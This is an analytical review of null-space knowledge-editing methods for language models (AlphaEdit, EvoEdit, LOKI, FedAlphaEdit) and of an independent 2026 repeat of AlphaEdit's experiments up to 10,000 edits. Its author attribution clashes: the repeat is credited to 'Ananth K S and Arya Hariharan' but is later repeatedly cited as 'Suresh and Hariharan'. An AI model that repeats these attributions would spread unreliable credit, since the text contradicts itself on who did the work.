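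In sequential editing, stronger protection could make the conflict worse. Suppose an editor records a company's new chief executive and must replace that name a year later. The second edit has the same key as the first. If the projection protects that key exactly, the key's permitted part is zero, so no update can write the correction. BetaEdit would face this problem after a refresh if the cut-off counts the key's direction as used. Liu and colleagues did not test repeated edits to one subject. A practical system would need to remove the outdated fact's key from the protected set before replacing the fact.

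### EvoEdit updates the projection after every batch

*EvoEdit*, which first appeared in October 2025, also extends the null space to earlier edits, but more often and at lower cost. After each batch, it projects the batch's keys with the current P and finds the main directions of the result. With these directions as the columns of Q, the new projection is

P_new = P − QQᵀ

In the toy case, once EvoEdit has written the edit with key (0, 0.6, 0.8), only the direction (0, 0.8, −0.6) remains open to later edits. The objective then needs no history term, because permitted updates cannot affect the earlier key. EvoEdit does this calculation using only the keys of the latest batch, whereas BetaEdit decomposes the full matrix C. For 500 edits to Llama-3 in batches of 100, EvoEdit took 8.9 seconds to compute its updates and projections, compared with 22.0 seconds for AlphaEdit's updates.

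One experiment edited Llama-3 one fact at a time and tested recall of the same 100 facts after the 100th edit and again after the 2,000th. Between the two tests, recall fell by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit. On paraphrases, it fell by 34% and 7%. With AlphaEdit, the model had therefore learned many of the facts it later failed to recall, even though AlphaEdit's history term is supposed to protect them.

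The next table compares the two after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 in batches of 100, under the pairwise rule.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 58.3 | 51.8 | 490 |
| EvoEdit | 98.3 | 91.2 | 63.9 | 614 |

EvoEdit has no penalty for leakage into preserved knowledge, so it closely resembles the BetaEdit ablation that only extended the projection, which failed within 5,000 single edits. EvoEdit may succeed because it refreshes the projection after every batch, because it makes only 100 updates, or both. The EvoEdit paper reports no run of 10,000 single edits, which would separate the two explanations.

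Its comparison at 2,000 edits offers less independent evidence than it appears to. The Llama-3 scores for RECT, PRUNE and AlphaEdit are identical to those in the original AlphaEdit comparison, which suggests they were copied. The table also lists the same MEMIT scores for Qwen2.5 7B as for Llama-3, which is almost certainly a copying error.

### LOKI uses the null space of the weights

*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, June 2026) takes its permitted directions from the weight matrix W, using those that W maps to zero, instead of sampling preserved keys. In Llama-3, W turns vectors of 14,336 numbers into vectors of 4,096, so there are at least 10,240 independent directions of this kind and no cut-off is needed.

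Updates restricted to the exact null space of W can still change preserved outputs, because a preserved key can have a component that W maps to zero but the update does not. In the toy case with W = (2, 1, 1), the smallest update that is orthogonal to W and changes the new edit's output by r is (−0.2r, 1.4r, −r). It shifts the preserved output by −0.2r, compared with 0.6r without protection.

LOKI's theorem does not guarantee that edits in the null space of W protect the preserved keys. It states that, if a layer's inputs have changed little since training, any direction the training inputs never used lies in that null space. Protection would require the reverse, that the preserved keys use no direction in the null space. If those keys use every direction at least slightly, the theorem applies only to the zero vector. However, Eskandar and colleagues found that the null space of W was closer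 to AlphaEdit's permitted directions than a random space of the same size was, so the two methods overlap in practice.

LOKI also chooses which layers to change for each edit. It gives a layer a higher score when the layer's internal state depends strongly on the model's final output and weakly on the input, then edits the highest-scoring layers. On Llama-3 it mostly chose late layers, whereas AlphaEdit always edits layers 4 to 8. LOKI then adjusts the weights by gradient descent, projecting each step onto the permitted directions.

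After 1,000 single ZsRE edits to Llama-3, LOKI averaged 0.89 across efficacy, generalization and specificity, compared with 0.76 for AlphaEdit. Most of the difference came from specificity, where LOKI scored 0.88 and AlphaEdit 0.65. Removing LOKI's projection reduced specificity to 0.49, and using AlphaEdit's fixed layers instead of the ones LOKI selects reduced the average to 0.77. Removing projection had a much larger effect here than in the earlier AlphaEdit tests, probably because LOKI has no key-based penalty to serve the same purpose.

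The gap was wider on longer texts. After 600 edits that corrected false statements in generated passages, Llama-3's perplexity on the corrected text was 1.14 with LOKI and about 9,000 with AlphaEdit. But LOKI's longest run had only 1,000 edits, too few to show whether it avoids the collapses seen in the *BetaEdit* experiments.

### Merging edits can break the null space

*FedAlphaEdit* (October 2026) deals with organisations that edit the same model separately and want to combine the results without sharing their lists of facts. Each organisation computes its own AlphaEdit update, and a server combines them. Adding or averaging the updates would keep the result in the null space, but averaging ten updates reduces each to a tenth of its strength. When this was tested, edit success was only 31.2%.

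The earlier method CollabEdit multiplies each update by a weight matrix Mᵢ before adding the updates together. These matrices suit MEMIT's formula but not AlphaEdit's. An update that satisfies ΔᵢK₀ = 0 need not satisfy ΔᵢMᵢK₀ = 0, because Mᵢ can turn preserved keys towards directions that Δᵢ changes. FedAlphaEdit therefore also collects a matrix from each participant that describes the participant's edit keys within the permitted directions. The server uses these matrices to reconstruct the update that AlphaEdit would have computed from all the facts together. The reconstruction is exact for a single layer with fixed keys.

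The main test split 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL among ten participants. Specificity here is the share of neighbouring prompts for which the model kept its original answer.

| Method | Edit success | Specificity | Update outside permitted directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, all facts together | 97.1% | 64.4% | about 0% |
| AlphaEdit with CollabEdit merging | 79.7% | 60.2% | 14% |
| FedAlphaEdit | 94.7% | 66.4% | about 0% |
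| MEMIT, all facts together | 90.8% | 64.4% | 26.6% |

FedAlphaEdit recovered most of the lost edits. When the researchers edited only one layer, its edit success was within 0.1 points of the score from editing all the facts together, so most of the remaining gap probably arises because edits to lower layers change the keys in higher ones. The method also worked on Qwen2.5 1.5B, but the researchers did not test larger models. Keeping the facts local does not guarantee privacy, because the matrices that participants share could reveal some of their edit keys.

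The MEMIT row bears on AlphaEdit's original claim because more than a quarter of MEMIT's update, measured by norm, lay outside the permitted directions, yet its specificity matched AlphaEdit's. AlphaEdit had the advantage of making more of the edits successfully for the same damage to neighbouring facts, but confining the update to the approximate null space did not reduce that damage.

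## June 2026: an independent repeat, newer models and 10,000 edits

Most of the AlphaEdit results above come from papers proposing competing editors, and their authors had little reason to get the best results from AlphaEdit. In June 2026, Ananth K S and Arya Hariharan, who had no rival method to promote, published a repeat of the AlphaEdit experiments. They ran the official code, changing only what its software dependencies required. They then added five more models, runs of up to 10,000 edits and three tests of the edited models' abilities.

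### The editing scores hold up at 2,000 edits

The repeat, like the original experiments, involved writing 2,000 facts in batches of 100. The table shows each published score followed by the score from the repeat, in per cent.

| Test | Llama-3 8B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, efficacy | 98.90 / 99.25 | 99.75 / 99.80 | 99.50 / 99.50 |
| CounterFact, generalization | 94.22 / 93.40 | 96.38 / 96.05 | 93.95 / 94.60 |
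| CounterFact, specificity | 67.88 / 68.96 | 75.48 / 75.70 | 66.39 / 66.05 |
| ZsRE, efficacy | 94.47 / 94.45 | 99.79 / 99.62 | 94.81 / 93.05 |
| ZsRE, generalization | 91.13 / 90.68 | 96.00 / 95.54 | 86.11 / 83.99 |
| ZsRE, specificity | 32.55 / 32.93 | 28.29 / 28.57 | 25.88 / 25.97 |

The largest gap is 2.1 points, so AlphaEdit's published scores did not come from a lucky run. But a repeat with the same code would also reproduce any mistakes in that code. Suresh and Hariharan also did not run MEMIT, RECT or PRUNE, so AlphaEdit's lead over those methods remains unchecked, and it was the least certain part of the original comparison.

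One claim they tested was that AlphaEdit leaves preserved knowledge unaffected. Their results do not support it in that strong form, because specificity on CounterFact fell about as far as in the original experiments.

### Incoherent text

Fluency and consistency, the two scores that depend on text the model writes, did not match earlier figures in the repeat. The next table shows both sets of results. The earlier figures for unedited models come from *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, the study that introduced REVIVE, and those for edited models come from the AlphaEdit paper.

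| Score | Llama-3 8B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, unedited | 635.47 / 568.69 | 622.01 / 515.41 | 626.69 / 526.45 |
| Fluency, edited | 622.49 / 569.48 | 618.50 / 522.45 | 597.88 / 546.99 |
| Consistency, unedited | 24.24 / 3.55 | 29.61 / 14.90 | 31.34 / 2.89 |
| Consistency, edited | 32.40 / 3.44 | 42.08 / 15.44 | 39.38 / 2.57 |

Both scores were already low before the first edit, so damage from editing cannot fully explain them. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the text-generation function in the official code, which processes prompts of different lengths together, starting from the length of the shortest. This may misalign the stored intermediate results for the longer prompts and garble the generated text.

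When Suresh and Hariharan replaced the function with a standard one and ran each prompt separately, the unedited models' consistency moved closer to the published values. The edited models' consistency stayed low, and their text was still incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether this came from a second fault in the code or from real damage caused by editing. In their conclusion, they still describe an "underlying structural output collapse", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

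The REVIVE researchers also used the official AlphaEdit implementation, and their unedited models scored normally. The generating function may therefore work with older software libraries and fail with the newer ones used in the repeat, though nobody has tested this. Editing alone would not easily explain the ruined text, because the AlphaEdit paper reported high consistency after the same 2,000 edits. Publishing samples of the edited models' text, with the library versions that produced them, would help settle the question.

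### Newer models

AlphaEdit's results varied widely on five models that the original paper did not cover. The table shows percentage scores before and after 2,000 edits.

| Model | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact specificity | ZsRE efficacy | ZsRE specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.65 → 99.80 | 84.01 → 79.97 | 40.93 → 96.81 | 37.23 → 46.26 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 11.20 → 97.45 | 87.14 → 66.46 | 32.66 → 92.88 | 28.19 → 29.62 |
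| Llama-3.2 1B | 15.25 → 91.70 | 85.12 → 59.97 | 29.85 → 88.04 | 26.40 → 24.92 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 46.35 → 48.85 | 54.46 → 49.70 | 2.15 → 0.00 | 3.23 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 12.80 → 45.25 | 86.08 → 55.24 | 10.85 → 0.43 | 12.39 → 0.50 |

Qwen2.5 lost 4 points of specificity on CounterFact, less than any of the three original models. The two Llama-3.2 models learned most of their edits but lost 21 and 25 points.

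Gemma-2's scores are those of a ruined model. Both CounterFact scores moved towards 50%, and both ZsRE scores fell almost to zero. If the model had ignored the edits, its CounterFact scores would have stayed near 13% and 86%.

Phi-3's scores were strange even before editing. Under the pairwise rule, the other unedited models gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 8% to 22% of cases, but Phi-3 did so in 46%. It gave "Paris" a probability of 0.00014 as the completion of "The capital of France is", and "Berlin" 0.00017. Yet it wrote fluent, factually coherent text when prompted with a subject's name.

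Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Phi-3's fused matrices are the cause. Phi-3 stacks several matrices into one, both in its attention part and in the first half of each feed-forward part, but the output matrix that AlphaEdit edits remains separate. They hypothesize that fusion changes the keys, so that the usual rules for choosing a layer and a token give the wrong location, but they did not inspect Phi-3's internal activations to check this. The hypothesis seems unlikely, because multiplying a vector by two stacked matrices gives the same numbers as multiplying it by each one separately.

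A measurement fault could also explain these scores. Phi-3's tokenizer splits the answer "Paris" into two tokens, and the first appears to be a bare space. If the code treats that space as the start of every answer, all answers will look about equally likely. That would produce pairwise scores near 50% and first-place scores near zero, as in the table. The same error could also make the editor optimize for the wrong token. This is also conjecture, but it would be easy to remove the extra token and repeat the test.

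For Gemma-2, the researchers did find a fault of this kind. Its tokenizer adds a beginning-of-text marker to every string, and the code scored that marker instead of the answer. After they corrected this, the unedited model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.20 and "Berlin" 0.00014. The scores in the table include the correction, so something else must have caused the failure.

They suggest the cause is a normalization layer in Gemma-2, which divides the feed-forward output by the root mean square of its entries before the model adds the result to the running sum. AlphaEdit computes its target as if the output were added unchanged.

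For example, suppose the edited matrix returns (3, 4) and the edit should shift the running sum by (1, 0). AlphaEdit changes the output to (4, 4). Ignoring the layer's learned scaling, normalization turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13) and (4, 4) into (1, 1). The running sum therefore shifts by (0.15, −0.13), which is far too small and points in a different direction.

Suresh and Hariharan also argue that normalization may break the protection of preserved knowledge, but it cannot do so when the null space is exact. In that case, the edited matrix gives the same output for a preserved key as before, so the normalized output is also the same. Normalization can still interfere with writing new facts, and it may alter the size of the small changes to preserved outputs that an approximate null space allows.

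Poor settings could also explain either failure. The official code had no configurations for the new models, so the researchers chose layers by a rule of thumb, typically between 15% and 30% of the way through the network. They report scores only after all 2,000 edits. Testing a single edit on an unedited Gemma-2 would show whether AlphaEdit fails to write facts into it at all or ruins it gradually.

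### CounterFact scores up to 10,000 edits

The longer runs covered the three original models and Llama-3.2 3B. The table gives efficacy and then specificity on CounterFact, in per cent, under the pairwise rule.

| Edits | Llama-3 8B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.80 / 89.48 | 15.70 / 83.41 | 22.10 / 78.05 | 11.20 / 87.14 |
| 2,000 | 99.25 / 68.96 | 99.80 / 75.70 | 99.50 / 66.05 | 97.45 / 66.46 |
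| 5,000 | 49.02 / 49.49 | 48.28 / 51.41 | 49.22 / 51.31 | 48.24 / 46.72 |
| 10,000 | 69.35 / 52.86 | 97.83 / 62.18 | 48.48 / 51.84 | 47.51 / 44.86 |

After 5,000 edits, all four models scored at chance. By 10,000, Llama-3 had partly recovered and GPT-J had recovered almost completely. Suresh and Hariharan do not determine whether GPT-J's recovery was real or an artifact of the evaluation.

A real recovery is very hard to believe. At 10,000 edits, GPT-J failed on only about 217 facts. Even if all of those were among the first 5,000, it would have recalled about 4,783 of that group, but it had recalled only 2,414 of them at the 5,000-edit test. If both scores came from one continuous run, GPT-J regained more than 2,300 facts without their being edited again. AlphaEdit has no mechanism for this, because its history term keeps the current outputs for earlier edits rather than repairing them.

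For Llama-3 and GPT-J, the scores at 10,000 edits are close to those in the REVIVE study. Llama-3 scored 60.75% on generalization and 52.86% on specificity, compared with 56.90% and 52.31% in REVIVE. GPT-J scored 89.66% and 62.18%, compared with 86.76% and 60.80%. This agreement makes a faulty run or evaluation at 5,000 edits more likely than four simultaneous collapses. GPT-2 XL's generalization at 10,000 edits also needs checking, because it was 48.67%, compared with 76.80% in REVIVE.

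Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the shared drop may happen because the null space has filled up. That would not explain why the drop comes at the same point in every model. If each edit used up one direction, 5,000 edits would use 78% of the 6,400 directions in GPT-2 XL's keys but only 31% of the 16,384 in GPT-J's.

### General abilities and refusals

Suresh and Hariharan tested the models' general abilities after every 1,000 edits. They repeated the six tasks from the AlphaEdit paper and added three:

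- BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- HellaSwag asks for the most sensible ending to a description.
- XSTest mixes unsafe requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that merely sound unsafe, which it should answer.

The table gives some of Llama-3 8B's F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edits | Sentiment | Grammar | MMLU | BoolQ | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
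| 0 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3,000 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 7,000 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 8,000 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

These scores are another reason to doubt the CounterFact result at 5,000 edits. A model that had lost both its edits and the neighbouring facts would be unlikely to keep most of its MMLU score. However, the paper does not specify which dataset supplied the edits for the ability tests, so the two tests may have followed separate runs with different facts, in which case the results could be compatible.

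Suresh and Hariharan describe the decline on the six original tasks as gradual. Sentiment and MMLU scores did fall gradually, but the paraphrase score dropped from 0.68 to 0.32 between 5,000 and 6,000 edits. They report a sharp decline on BoolQ and XSTest. Over the same interval, BoolQ fell from 0.61 to 0.15 and XSTest from 0.84 to 0.33. Smaller changes may be noise. For example, MMLU rose to 0.68 after the first 1,000 edits, but editing in false facts is unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge.

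On a balanced test with two possible answers, a model that always gives the same answer has an average F1 score of 0.33. Llama-3's XSTest score stayed at exactly this level from 6,000 edits on, so the model probably no longer distinguished unsafe requests from harmless ones. The score would be the same whether it refused every request or answered every one. Scores on BoolQ and the paraphrase task collapsed in the same interval, which suggests a general breakdown rather than a specific loss of safety training.

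The GPT-J and GPT-2 XL results provide little evidence about refusals, because the models scored only 0.41 and 0.42 on XSTest before editing, not far above the score for a constant answer. Their MMLU scores also started below 0.2, so some of their results look stable mostly because the scores had little room to fall.

The most worrying result for AlphaEdit came well within the original paper's range of 3,000 edits. Llama-3.2 3B scored 0.85 on sentiment and 0.54 on MMLU before editing, but only 0.33 and 0.16 after 1,000 edits. After 2,000, its MMLU score was 0.09 and its BoolQ score had dropped from 0.58 to 0.07, yet it still recalled 97.45% of its CounterFact edits and 92.88% of its ZsRE edits. High recall therefore does not show that AlphaEdit has kept a model usable, and the original paper's result for Llama-3 8B does not extend to this smaller model.

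### When does AlphaEdit break Llama-3?

Three studies give different breaking points for Llama-3 8B. The table counts both facts and weight updates.

| Experiment | Facts per update | Result | Updates by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and Hariharan, CounterFact | 100, presumably | At chance by 5,000 facts, a doubtful result | 50 |
| Suresh and Hariharan, general tasks | 100, presumably | Most tasks fail between 5,000 and 8,000 facts | 50 to 80 |
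| REVIVE study, general tasks | 100 | Complete collapse after 8,000 facts | 80 |
| REVIVE study, CounterFact | 1 | 93.83% efficacy after 3,000 facts | 3,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, CounterFact | 1 | 97.3% efficacy after 300 facts, 0% after 5,000 | 5,000 |

The gap between the repeat and the REVIVE study may be smaller than it looks. The repeat shows when scores began to fall, while REVIVE's figure of 8,000 edits marks the end of the decline. By 8,000 edits, most of the repeat's task scores had also fallen to what a model would get by always giving the same answer. The exact scores are not comparable because Suresh and Hariharan changed how their scripts extract answers and handle long prompts.

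The total number of edited facts is a better guide to when Llama-3 breaks than the number of updates. The model had broken after 80 updates of 100 facts each, or 8,000 facts, but it still recalled nearly all its edits after 3,000 updates of one fact each.

Batch size probably matters too. After 10,000 ZsRE facts, the REVIVE study measured AlphaEdit's efficacy on Llama-3 at 90.57% with batches of 100, while Liu and colleagues measured zero with single edits. On GPT-J, the corresponding figures were 87.84% and 88.3%. Many small updates may therefore make Llama-3 fail after fewer edits without affecting GPT-J in the same way. This is a conjecture, because the two studies also used different code and perhaps different settings. Testing it would require writing the same facts with the same code in batches of 1, 10 and 100 until the model failed.

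Different scoring rules cannot explain that contrast on ZsRE, since both studies required the new answer to rank first. They also cannot explain the zero on CounterFact after 5,000 single edits, because specificity fell to zero too, from about 22% before editing, so the model had broken down by any standard. The scoring rule does affect how partial damage looks. Chance is 50% under the pairwise rule, so an efficacy of 69.35% after 10,000 edits does not show that most edits survived.

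Liu and colleagues specify the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 8B. The other two studies do not specify a version, but the example command in Fang and colleagues' code uses the instruction-tuned one. The repeat probably used it too, because a model without refusal training would be unlikely to score 0.84 on XSTest. The repeat's CounterFact scores before editing also match those in the AlphaEdit paper almost exactly. A difference in version is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but the papers do not give enough detail to rule it out.

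Suresh and Hariharan and the REVIVE researchers both ran the official implementation of AlphaEdit, and their results for Llama-3 on CounterFact agree closely at 10,000 edits, so differences in editing code are unlikely to explain the gap between those two studies. Liu and colleagues released their own code, which uses the different AlphaEdit settings mentioned earlier. That code is unlikely to have a general fault, since GPT-J still recalled 82.6% of its CounterFact edits after 10,000 AlphaEdit updates, but one of its settings could suit GPT-J but not Llama-3.

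Chance may also have affected the breaking points. The error margins in the repeat cover variation between test questions, not between runs, and none of the three studies reports how the breaking point changes when the same facts are edited in a different order.
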